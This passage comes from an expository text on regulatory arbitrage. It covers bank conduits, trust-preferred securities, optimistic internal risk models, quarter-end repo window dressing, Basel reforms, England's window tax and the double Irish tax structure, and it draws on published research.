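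Banks worded their guarantees as liquidity guarantees but defined default in a way that made them work like credit guarantees. As Acharya and colleagues explain, the contracts usually declared an asset in default only when its credit rating fell below investment grade or when late payments passed a set level. Both tend to happen slowly. Half of all new commercial paper matured overnight, so investors who heard bad news could quickly take their money back, and the sponsor had to pay them because the assets were not yet officially in default.

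### The capital for $100 million of loans

For $100 million of ordinary company loans, the requirements in the United States were as follows.

| Arrangement | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's own balance sheet | $8 million |
| Loans in a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| Loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before July 2004 | None |
| Loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, after July 2004 | $0.8 million |

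The last figure is $100 million × 10% × 8%, because a rule treated 10 percent of the guaranteed amount as a loan. Most conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 percent of their assets, which would add roughly $0.4 million to $0.8 million to either of the last two rows.

The 2004 rule raised the requirement, but it relieved the banks because they had faced a larger increase. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden its debts in vehicles similar to conduits, and the board that sets American accounting standards responded by reviewing such vehicles. By December 2003 it had told banks to consolidate their conduits, which means counting a conduit's assets as their own. If the capital rules had followed the accounting rules, the requirement would have risen to the full $8 million. Instead, in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently allowed sponsors to exclude consolidated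 conduit assets from their risk-weighted total.

American banks still had to pass a leverage test, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. This test counted all assets shown in the accounts, so consolidation would have brought back a requirement of $4 million on the $100 million of loans, at a minimum of 4 percent.

But the accounting rule exempted a conduit if an outsider had agreed to bear its expected loss, meaning the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Suppose a conduit holds $100 million of loans with a 0.2 percent chance of losing half their value. The expected loss is 0.1 percent, or $100,000. An investor who buys a note agreeing to bear the first $100,000 of losses satisfies the rule, but the bank still bears nearly all of the $50 million loss if the loans default. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that such notes amounted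 to about a tenth of one percent of conduit assets. Most large American banks issued them. Citibank restructured two of its largest conduits this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

A rough calculation by Acharya and colleagues suggests that conduits existed only because of the lower requirement. They assume, as in the example above, that equity costs 5 percentage points more than short-term debt, so full capital would cost $400,000 a year on $100 million of loans. Based on the fees two banks reported, a conduit of that size earned about $100,000 a year, so with full capital it would have lost $300,000. On the same assumptions, the 2004 charge cost $40,000 and left a profit of $60,000. Two banks' fees are weak evidence for a whole industry, but even if the estimate is off by a fair amount, full capital would still have cost more than a conduit earned.

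### Which banks used them

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all 938 conduits that the agency rated between 2001 and 2009. At the start of 2007, $1.24 trillion of paper from 301 conduits was outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74 percent of it. Liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent and credit guarantees only 13 percent. The rest had weaker guarantees that left investors with some risk. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of paper, slightly more than its regulatory capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued more than twice its capital.

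To test whether banks used conduits to escape capital requirements, they followed 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets from 2000 to 2006. If that was the motive, banks short of capital should have used conduits more. The obvious check, comparing conduit use with the regulatory capital ratio, showed only a weak relation, too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Acharya and colleagues had expected this, because conduits raise the regulatory ratio. A bank short of capital that sets up a conduit then reports a ratio like other banks', just as the plant that tunes for its emissions test reports the same reading as one that always runs clean. So they turned to equity divided by total assets, which banks had less reason to manage. The relation with this ratio was strong, with a one-standard-deviation rise accompanying a fall in liquidity-guaranteed paper equal to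 about 10 percent of the bank's equity, or 40 percent of the average amount.

Acharya and colleagues found no relation between banks' equity and credit-guaranteed paper. This is the best evidence in the study that the capital rule itself drove the choice. If banks with little equity had liked conduits for some other reason, such as the fees, they should also have liked conduits with credit guarantees, which were almost the same product without the saving in capital.

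The timing supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Conduits stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004, after the regulators' decision. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007. Lending of all kinds was booming in those years, but paper from mortgage companies and other sponsors that did not face bank capital rules did not rise similarly. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are limited evidence, but they show that a simple rule was available to regulators at the time.

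### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Money market funds began to refuse new conduit paper. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight borrowing rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. By December, outstanding paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

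No investor whose paper had a liquidity guarantee lost money through the end of 2008, as one would expect if the paper had a credit guarantee. Where guarantees were weaker, 7 percent of one type of paper and 17 percent of another defaulted. Across all conduits, 2.5 percent of paper defaulted.

The sponsors therefore took most of the losses, but their exact size is unknown because banks did not publish them. Acharya and colleagues assumed that conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The split between the two groups is much more certain than the totals.

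In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a similar bank with no conduits. The same comparison for each month from January to July showed no clear difference, so investors apparently had not marked these banks down before the run.

The amount of capital that banks avoided holding was small compared with the trouble that resulted. For the 30 largest sponsors, full capital requirements on conduit assets would have totaled $69 billion, or about 6 percent of their capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and $12.5 billion of conduit paper, and on August 17 it became the first bank to need a rescue. Capital of 8 percent would not have covered every possible loss, but Acharya and colleagues argue that the requirement would have made most conduits too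 expensive to set up.

### Banks that left the opportunity alone

If every bank wants to escape its capital requirement, we would expect each one to have used whatever device it could afford. We can't test this by looking at conduits, because they were expensive to set up and only the largest banks had them. Boyson and colleagues found them at 25 of 857 American bank holding companies, the companies that own banks.

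Bank holding companies also used a cheaper device, the trust-preferred security. The holding company creates a trust, which sells preferred shares to investors and lends the proceeds back to the company. The loan ranks behind almost all the company's other debts, and the company deducts the interest from its taxable income. It can postpone interest payments for five years but must repay the loan within 30 or 40. From October 1996, the Federal Reserve let holding companies count these securities toward Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, up to a quarter of a total slightly broader than Tier 1.

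Suppose a company with $8 million of common equity issues $2 million of trust-preferred securities and uses the money to buy back shares. Its Tier 1 capital is still $8 million, but its owners now have only $6 million at stake. Unlike a conduit, which reduces the assets counted in the capital ratio, this method inflates the capital.

The history suggests that banks issued these securities because of the capital rule. Other companies had issued similar securities since 1993 for the tax deduction, but banks issued none until the Federal Reserve's decision. When an accounting change put the Tier 1 treatment in doubt between December 2003 and April 2005, new issues fell by about 20 percent.

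Of the 857 companies, 518 issued trust-preferred securities between 1996 and 2012 and the rest never did. Boyson and colleagues attribute the difference to how much risk each bank wanted. A bank with loyal depositors and profitable long-term customers has a lot to lose if it fails, so it may choose to hold more capital than the rule requires. The requirement doesn't bind such a bank and has a shadow price of zero, so the bank gains nothing from a device that loosens it.

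The data fit this account. Banks with higher Tier 1 ratios, and banks that the stock market valued more highly relative to their assets, relied less on trust-preferred securities. If one bank's Tier 1 ratio was about 4 points higher than another's, the securities' share of its capital was about 6 percentage points lower. The effect was much smaller within the same bank over time, where a 2-point rise in the ratio went with a drop of 0.6 percentage points in the share. Most of the pattern therefore comes from lasting differences between banks, some of which may be unmeasured.

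The evidence gave less support to two rival explanations. Some economists thought banks took such risks because they were too big for the government to let fail, but the results hardly changed when Boyson and colleagues dropped every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Others blamed managers who gambled with shareholders' money, but banks whose managers and directors owned more of the shares used more of the securities. All the banks that sponsored conduits had also issued the securities, as one would expect if a bank constrained by the limit tries every way around it.

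This is evidence against the idea that every profit-seeking firm under a rule will look for a way around it. It is weaker evidence that the other 40 percent were unwilling to do so in principle, because a bank with plenty of capital may have avoided the loophole only because it didn't need it. Banks that needed more capital because they grew quickly or took over rivals did raise their share of trust-preferred securities.

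Small banks also found it expensive to issue these securities on their own. In 2000, the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney began pooling many small issues and selling them together, and banks with less than $1 billion in assets soon joined in. Measuring the securities' appeal by their use in 1999 would therefore have underestimated it. The share of companies with trust-preferred securities rose from under 10 percent at the start to about 80 percent by the end of 2005, partly because companies without them were more likely to disappear in mergers.

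American regulators disagreed about whether these securities were a loophole. The Federal Reserve accepted them partly because foreign banks and American insurers could already count similar instruments as capital. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when a bank fails, did not let the banks inside the holding companies count them, because it thought they gave too little support. The financial crisis supported the FDIC's view, as holding companies with more of these securities had lower returns on equity, worse share price performance and a greater need for government money during the crisis.

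### Closing the gap after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 began phasing out trust-preferred securities as Tier 1 capital at larger banks. The fix for conduits had three parts.

In 2009 the American accounting standards board dropped the expected-loss test, which had let banks keep conduits off their balance sheets by selling a tiny note. Under the new test, a company must consolidate a vehicle if it has the power to run it and a significant share of its gains or losses. Sponsors had to bring conduits back onto their balance sheets, and bank regulators then withdrew the exclusion from capital requirements they had granted in 2004. Both changes were necessary. European banks had already consolidated their conduits under international accounting standards before the crisis, but most of their regulators went on calculating capital as if the conduits were still off the balance sheet.

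Regulators also raised the capital requirement for the guarantees. The second Basel accord, which several European banks had adopted by 2007, counted 20 percent of a liquidity guarantee as a loan, and a revision in 2009 raised this to 50 percent. At a risk weight of 100 percent, the $100 million conduit would need $1.6 million of capital under the 20 percent rule and $4 million under the 50 percent rule. By the earlier arithmetic, $4 million of capital would cost the sponsor $200,000 a year, so a conduit that earns it $100,000 a year would no longer be worth setting up.

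The third part was an international leverage ratio. Basel III, the accord that followed the crisis, requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, including many promises that don't appear on the balance sheet. Boyson and colleagues report that regulators believe this ratio is much harder to arbitrage than a requirement based on risk weights. Acharya and colleagues cite research that gives this belief some support, finding that plain leverage predicted how bank shares would fare in the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did. However, plain leverage was informative partly because many banks had no reason to manage it, and making it a requirement gives them one.

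A leverage ratio is also a flat weight, applied to everything a bank owns. Basel III separately requires Tier 1 capital of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. The two minimums are equal when a bank's average risk weight is 50 percent. Below that, the leverage ratio requires more capital, so a bank with an average weight of 40 percent can swap safe assets for riskier ones until the average reaches 50 without needing more capital. Above 50, the risk-weighted rule requires more, and further swaps raise the amount of capital the bank needs. Each rule limits some of the arbitrage that the other allows, so the two together leave less room for it than either would alone.

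Banks have since found other ways to reduce the capital their lending requires. In a credit risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to bear the first losses on them. Suppose investors put up $10 million in cash to cover the first $10 million of losses on $100 million of company loans, and the remaining $90 million gets a weight of 20 percent. The bank's capital requirement falls from $8 million to $1.44 million. Unlike the buyers of conduit paper, these investors lose money if the loans go bad. A bank can also lend to a private credit fund, which makes the company loans itself and whose investors take the first losses.

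Supervisors suspect that some of this risk returns to the banks, because banks also lend to funds that sell them protection. If the investors in the example borrowed $7 million of their $10 million from the same bank and have no other assets, a $10 million loss on the protected loans costs them $3 million and the bank $7 million. The terms of each deal show how much capital it saves, but not how the investors raised their money. A supervisor who looks only at the bank that bought the protection will also miss any loan to the investors from another bank.

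## Bank capital after 2004: letting banks measure their own risk

The 1988 accord's flat weight for company loans had given banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers. In 2004 the Basel Committee issued Basel II, under which the capital requirement for a loan could depend on the borrower's chance of default. Supervisors had no practical way to estimate that chance for every company in a country, but large banks already estimated it when deciding whom to lend to. The accord let these banks calculate their capital requirements with their own statistical models, once a supervisor had approved them.

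Regulators expected the new rules to match capital more closely to risk by requiring more of it for riskier loans. But each bank's requirement now depended on its own measure of risk. Daníelsson had warned three years earlier that a risk model breaks down when regulators rely on it.

### How a lower estimate saves capital

Under Basel II, a bank could keep the standard approach, which gave companies without a credit rating a 100 percent risk weight, or apply to use internal ratings. A bank with internal ratings estimated the probability that a company would default within a year, and a formula converted this into a risk weight. In the simpler version, regulators set the formula's other inputs, such as the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, while in the advanced version the bank estimated those too.

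Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company without collateral and estimates the company's chance of default at 0.38 percent. The formula gives a risk weight of 65 percent, so the bank needs €5.2 million of capital. If the true chance is 0.54 percent, the weight should be 76 percent and the capital €6.1 million. The lower estimate reduces the bank's required capital by €0.9 million, which saves it about €45,000 a year if equity costs 5 percentage points more than debt.

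A supervisor would find this error hard to prove. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the bank should see about four defaults a year if its estimate is right and five or six if the higher figure is right. Chance alone typically moves the count by about two, so a year with five defaults fits either estimate.

### What German banks reported

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, including 45 large ones that chose internal ratings. These banks could not switch all their loans at once. They had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, typically over five years. Once a portfolio had switched, the bank could not move it back. This gradual process made it possible to compare loans that had switched to internal ratings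 with loans that had not.

For several years, then, the same bank's estimated default rates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. The bank reported both sets of estimates to the supervisor. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were as follows.

| | Estimates set the capital | Estimates did not set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
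| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that affected capital were too optimistic in each of the five years, while those with no effect on capital were slightly too pessimistic.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one on each system. German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the likelihood of the same event. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted toward capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't.

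The formula is also steepest for the safest companies, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on their loans. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under internal ratings into four equal groups by risk and found the largest errors in the safest group.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100 lent, from reported estimates | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
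|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

On these figures, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their loans, 76 percent more than they had to hold. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of this.

Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. Among banks with capital ratios above 16.7 percent, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Banks with plenty of capital had also used trust-preferred securities less.

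Banks underestimated default risk mainly on new loans. They do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, since those estimates did not change noticeably when a loan's portfolio moved to internal ratings. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Loans outside the new system showed no such difference.

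Behn and colleagues suggest that the banks left out unfavorable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. A bank could not alter an approved model without permission, but it had some choice about what information to enter. So the model could have passed an honest test on old loans and still failed on new ones, much as the Phillips curve failed once governments relied on it.

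### What the banks knew

The interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew their estimates were too low. A bank that believed its borrowers were unusually safe would normally charge them less, but these banks charged more where they reported less risk. Behn and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared loans to the same company in the same year. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, so they could not have made this comparison.

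This evidence is weaker because the German credit register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. The inferred rates closely matched the true ones in a small sample where both were available.

Even accurate rates do not prove that anyone lied. The employee who sets a loan's price may work in a different department from the one who prepares the regulatory estimate, and neither needs to know that the price and the estimate imply different levels of risk. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud, and they consider several explanations that are more innocent.

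The recession does not seem to fully explain why the banks underestimated defaults on these loans. Models fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones, but the same banks' estimates for their other loans had no such bias, and the difference between the two groups persisted through the recovery.

Another possible explanation is that banks first switched the portfolios with the most optimistic models. Supervisors insisted on reliable models, which made this difficult, and the models for portfolios that switched early were better at identifying which borrowers would default. The order of switching also would not explain why new loans were worse than old ones within portfolios that had already switched.

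A third explanation, the winner's curse, is harder to dismiss. Suppose three banks honestly put a company's chance of default at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 percent, and the true figure is 0.6. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the register contains only the estimate of 0.4. Internal ratings strengthen the effect, because an optimistic bank also needs less capital and so can charge less. Behn and colleagues concede that they can't rule this explanation out. But it doesn't fit well with the higher interest rates, since the winning bank should have charged less.

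If the winner's curse explains part of the result, the capital rule made the estimates worse without anyone deliberately altering them. Penalizing dishonesty would not reduce this part of the error, but the banks' estimates would be more accurate if they all shared their information.

### Several banks, one borrower

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median and another's 69 percent above it.

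Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. If a bank's Tier 1 ratio was 1 percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's default probability was about 0.07 percentage points lower, roughly a tenth of the typical estimate. Across whole loan portfolios, banks' estimates could differ by as much as 1 percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that a difference that large could change the typical portfolio's risk-weighted assets by a third.

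As in the study of conduits, the accounting works against this result, because lower estimates raise a bank's reported capital ratio.

Plosser and Santos found that a bank's risk estimates fell when its own capital ratio fell. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come only from lasting differences between banks, as it should if banks with little capital were less cautious and honestly saw less risk. The pattern was also at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower. This is evidence against the explanation that banks with little capital joined only the loans they felt optimistic about.

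The interest rates that banks charged again provide a check on their reported risk estimates, which explained those rates less well for banks with less capital. A bank that was merely optimistic would presumably use the same optimistic estimate to set its prices. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), repeats this finding.

The study does not show whose estimates were right, because it compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. Those banks may have been preparing for the rule, or their estimates may have differed for another reason.

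The German and American studies differ on which loans the incentive affects most. Behn and colleagues expected the most underreporting on the safest loans, where a small cut in reported risk saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected the link with low capital to be strongest on risky loans, where a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Both predictions come from the same formula, and both teams found what they expected. Because the same motive can explain either pattern, neither pattern is much evidence for it. The case rests more on the finding both studies share, that banks short of capital reported less risk on the same borrower.

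### Shrinking for the reporting date

A bank that knows the date the regulator will check can also lower its figures for that date and report them all accurately.

Repurchase agreements, or repos, make this easy. In a typical repo, a securities dealer sells $10.1 million of government bonds to a money market fund for $10 million in cash and agrees to buy them back the next day for $10,000,556. This is in effect an overnight loan secured by the bonds. A dealer can shrink its balance sheet within a day by not renewing its repos.

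Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $140 billion of assets. Its leverage ratio is 2.86 percent, below the 3 percent minimum. If it sells $10 billion of bonds on the last day of the quarter and doesn't renew the repos that financed them, it reports a ratio of 3.08 percent. It can borrow the money again and buy the bonds back the next morning.

Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found this pattern in daily US data from July 2008 to July 2014. The data cover the part of the repo market where one of two large banks handles the cash and bonds for both sides.

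| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Typical repo borrowing ($ billion) | Fall on the last day of the quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 725 | 11 |
| Europe | 856 | 151 |
| Japan | 43 | 9 |

Total borrowing fell by about $170 billion, a tenth of the market and more than twice the fall during the turmoil of 2008. Two thirds of it returned on the first day of the new quarter. The fall in the American banks' borrowing was too small to distinguish from chance. They had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, while the foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures.

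American and foreign banks differ in other ways, and Munyan treats the reporting rule as a likely but unproven main cause. But borrowing did not drop at month-ends that were not also quarter-ends, so ordinary month-end business can't explain the pattern. Lenders were not withdrawing either, since before September 2013 money market funds had about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they could not invest anywhere. Dealers whose parent banks had the most debt relative to capital in one quarter also cut their borrowing most at the end of the next quarter.

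Averaging makes the maneuver much less useful. If the bank in the example drops its $10 billion of repos for the last five of 62 trading days, its average ratio is only 2.87 percent. To average 3 percent, it would have to go without them for 42 days, and so borrow less for most of the quarter. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, American and British banks report most parts of the leverage ratio as daily averages.

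Federal Reserve (2025) data show that dealers, both foreign and American, were still adjusting at quarter-ends in 2023 and 2024. They moved more of their lending into central clearing, where they can offset what they lend against what they borrow and report a smaller balance sheet.

The largest banks have a similar incentive at the end of each year. Regulators add a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, based on a score of each bank's size and activities. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that these banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their surcharges. The reductions were largest at banks that had the most to gain and at those whose balance sheets were easiest to adjust.

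As Naylor (2024) points out, the score also depends on a bank's share of the total for all banks, so when a few banks cut their activity, the other banks' scores rise. Suppose four banks each have 25 units of activity, and any bank with more than 26 percent of the total pays a surcharge. Two of them cut back to 20 units for the year-end. The total falls to 90, so the two banks that changed nothing now have almost 28 percent each and pay the surcharge, although they are no more dangerous than before. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year for this score too.

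### Limits on the models

The Basel Committee responded to the problems with internal ratings when it completed Basel III in 2017. The package sets a minimum for each estimated default probability, specifies more closely how banks must make their estimates, and adds an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give.

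Each individual estimate of a company's probability of default must be at least 0.05 percent. In the safest German group, the average estimate was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent, so this minimum would have corrected only a small part of the error.

The output floor is stronger, but its effect depends on the bank's other loans. The standard approach requires €8 of capital per €100 lent to an unrated company, so the floor is €5.8. A bank that made only loans like those in the safest German group would have to hold €5.8 instead of €1.9, close to the €6.1 that actual defaults implied. If half its loans were in the safest group and half in the riskiest, its own estimates would give an average of €7.7, although actual defaults implied €10.2. Because €7.7 is above the floor, the floor would not raise the bank's requirement, and the bank would still gain by underestimating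 the risk of its safe loans.

When the floor does bind, a bank can't reduce its required capital by lowering its risk estimates. But an extra loan to any unrated company then requires the same capital however risky the company is, which brings back the preference for risky borrowers that Basel II was meant to remove.

Governments have been slow to adopt the package, although defaults in Germany had been exceeding the banks' estimates since 2008. The European Union has applied its version since January 2025, with a floor that starts at 50 percent and rises in steps to 72.5 percent. That same month, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its start to January 2027. American regulators proposed in July 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks objected strongly, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans for a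 revised proposal.

Supervisors can also examine the models more strictly without waiting for a new rule. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since banks would adapt even to models that supervisors had written. But Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that the choice of supervisor does matter. After a European supervisor took over the largest banks from national supervisors, those banks had to hold more capital than locally supervised banks for loans to the same company. National supervisors had been more lenient toward larger banks.

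A supervisor could also collect the interest rate on each loan and question any bank that charges a high rate on a loan it reports as low-risk. A bank could hide the mismatch by charging less, but on the €100 million loan, cutting the rate by 0.9 percentage points, the average difference in the German data, would cost €900,000 a year, while the lower default estimate saved about €45,000. The bank might instead replace part of the interest with fees, so the supervisor would have to collect those as well.

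## Tax codes: thresholds, shelters and profit shifting

A bank can lower a risk estimate without changing anything about the loan, but taxpayers sometimes have to change something physical to lower their bills, which makes the avoidance visible to anyone in the street. After England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, people bricked up windows.

### The window tax

The window tax was meant to tax people according to their wealth, as measured by how many windows their houses had. Assessors could count windows from outside, whereas collectors of an earlier tax on fireplaces had to go into people's homes, which caused great resentment. But window counts were a poor measure of wealth. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

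*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) lists the rates that applied from 1747. A house with up to nine windows owed nothing. A house with 10 to 14 owed 6 pence a year for every window, including the first nine. The rate rose to 9 pence at 15 windows and to a shilling (12 pence) at 20. Each step was a notch, a threshold at which a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in the tax.

| Windows | Tax per year | Share of houses in the sample |
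|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 4.2% |
| 9 | None | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5 shillings | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6 shillings 6 pence | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7 shillings | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11 shillings 3 pence | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13 shillings 6 pence | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14 shillings 3 pence | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20 shillings | 1.0% |

A tenth window added 5 shillings a year to the tax on a house, when the average annual income was a little under 400 shillings. If Parliament had taxed only the windows beyond the ninth, the tenth would have added 6 pence, and few people would have bricked it up.

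The shares in the table come from tax records for 496 houses between 1747 and 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Houses cluster just below each threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in a different part of England, so local building styles may explain some of the difference. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because seven was the largest number of windows that escaped the new tax.

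Some households kept ten windows even though bricking one up would have lowered their tax. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households, each choosing its preferred number of windows under a simplified version of the tax. None chose ten, because a household that wanted ten windows would always do better with nine or with several more. In the real sample, about one house in 24 had ten. Their occupants may have valued the tenth window, or may not have got round to having it bricked up.

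Some households broke the law instead. They boarded up windows until the assessor had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as a storeroom, which was exempt. The 1747 act set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that a household reopened without telling the surveyor, but none for windows that stayed bricked up. The fine was at least 20 times the yearly tax on the window, and it seems to have reduced evasion considerably.

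When a household bricked up a window to avoid the tax, it lost the light and the government collected nothing. Oates and Schwab estimate in a simulation that this kind of loss equaled 13.4 percent of the revenue. In city tenements the landlord owed the tax, so he saved the money while his tenants lived without fresh air. A doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families lived behind bricked-up windows. His diagnosis may not be reliable, but medical officers kept petitioning Parliament about the tax, and Parliament repealed it in 1851.

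### The double Irish

The tax on a company's profit can also change sharply at a national border. Unlike a householder with ten windows, a multinational can often pay the lower tax without moving its staff, customers or products.

The double Irish, which Google and other companies used, shows how profit shifting works. Suppose an American company has written successful software and wants to sell it in Europe. It sets up two subsidiaries, both registered in Ireland.

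1. The American parent sells the first subsidiary, call it Holdings, the right to use the software outside the United States. It does this early, while the software's value is uncertain and a low price is easy to defend.
2. The directors of Holdings run it from Bermuda, which at the time had no tax on company profits.
3. Holdings licenses the software to the second subsidiary, Sales, which has offices and staff in Dublin and sells to customers across Europe.
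4. Sales earns €100 million before paying for the license. It pays Holdings a royalty of €95 million and deducts this from its profit.

Ireland taxes the remaining €5 million at 12.5 percent and collects €625,000. Bermuda collects nothing on the €95 million. The group has paid 0.6 percent on its €100 million profit. It would have paid €12.5 million if all of the profit had stayed in Sales, and €35 million at the American rate of the time.

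The structure works because two definitions of residence fail to meet. American law treated a company as resident where it was registered, so to the American authorities Holdings was Irish. For companies like this one, Irish law asked where the directors ran the business, so to the Irish authorities Holdings was in Bermuda. Neither country counted Holdings as its own. (Many groups also passed the royalty through a company in the Netherlands, because Ireland would have taxed a payment made directly to Bermuda. This was the "Dutch sandwich.")

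The group also had to avoid American tax on the royalty. The United States generally taxed the profits of foreign subsidiaries only when the parent brought them home, but it taxed royalties between subsidiaries immediately. Under "check-the-box" regulations from the 1990s, however, a group could tick a box on a form to have the American authorities treat Sales as a branch of Holdings. A company can't pay a royalty to itself, so the United States disregarded the €95 million payment. Ireland still treated Sales and Holdings as two companies and allowed the deduction.

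Schneier uses the double Irish as his example of a vulnerability that comes from the interaction of several countries' laws. An official could read the whole Irish tax code, or the whole American one, without finding it.

Ireland changed its definition of residence for new companies in 2015 and gave existing ones until the end of 2020 to adapt. But its tax treaties took precedence over the new definition, and its treaty with Malta still treated a company as resident where its directors ran it. Some groups therefore registered a company in Ireland and ran it from Malta, an arrangement known as the single malt. The two governments closed that route in 2018. Other groups moved their software and patents to companies resident in Ireland, which could deduct the cost of buying the rights from their profits for years.

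### How much profit moves

Companies don't label shifted profits in their accounts, so Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, inferred the total by comparing firms' profits with the wages they paid. In most countries, firms made 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages. Local firms in tax havens made about the same, but foreign-owned firms in Ireland made $8 of profit per dollar of wages.

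Suppose foreign firms in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profit, while local firms make 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages. At the local ratio, the foreign firms would have made $5 billion, so the method counts the other $75 billion as shifted. The total shifted to all havens in 2015 came to $616 billion, or 36 percent of the profits multinationals booked outside their home countries. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and other companies about a quarter.

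Some of the gap in profitability between foreign and Irish firms in Ireland may be real, since a drug factory needs more machinery per worker than a restaurant. Where Tørsløv and colleagues had detailed data, they found that differences in machinery and other capital could explain at most 10 percent of the gap. They also estimated shifted profits a second way, by adding up the unusually large royalties, fees and interest that havens receive from other countries, and got $649 billion, close to the first figure.

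Other critics suspect double counting. If a holding company in Luxembourg owns a subsidiary in Ireland and includes the subsidiary's profit in its own income, a careless total will count that profit twice. The accounting scholars Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued that this had badly inflated estimates based on American data. Gidron, Wier and Zucman reply in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the 36 percent figure comes from national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms, which do not count profits twice.

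Studies of individual companies usually find much less shifting. One reason is missing data. Tørsløv and colleagues could trace only 17 percent of multinationals' profits to a subsidiary in Orbis, the commercial database that most of these studies use. Apple reported worldwide profits of €55.3 billion in 2016, but its subsidiaries in the database accounted for €2 billion. Another reason is that the studies typically relate the logarithm of a subsidiary's profit to the tax rate. A subsidiary that has shifted everything reports a profit of zero, which has no logarithm, so it is left out. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* estimates that leaving out these subsidiaries misses about half of all shifting.

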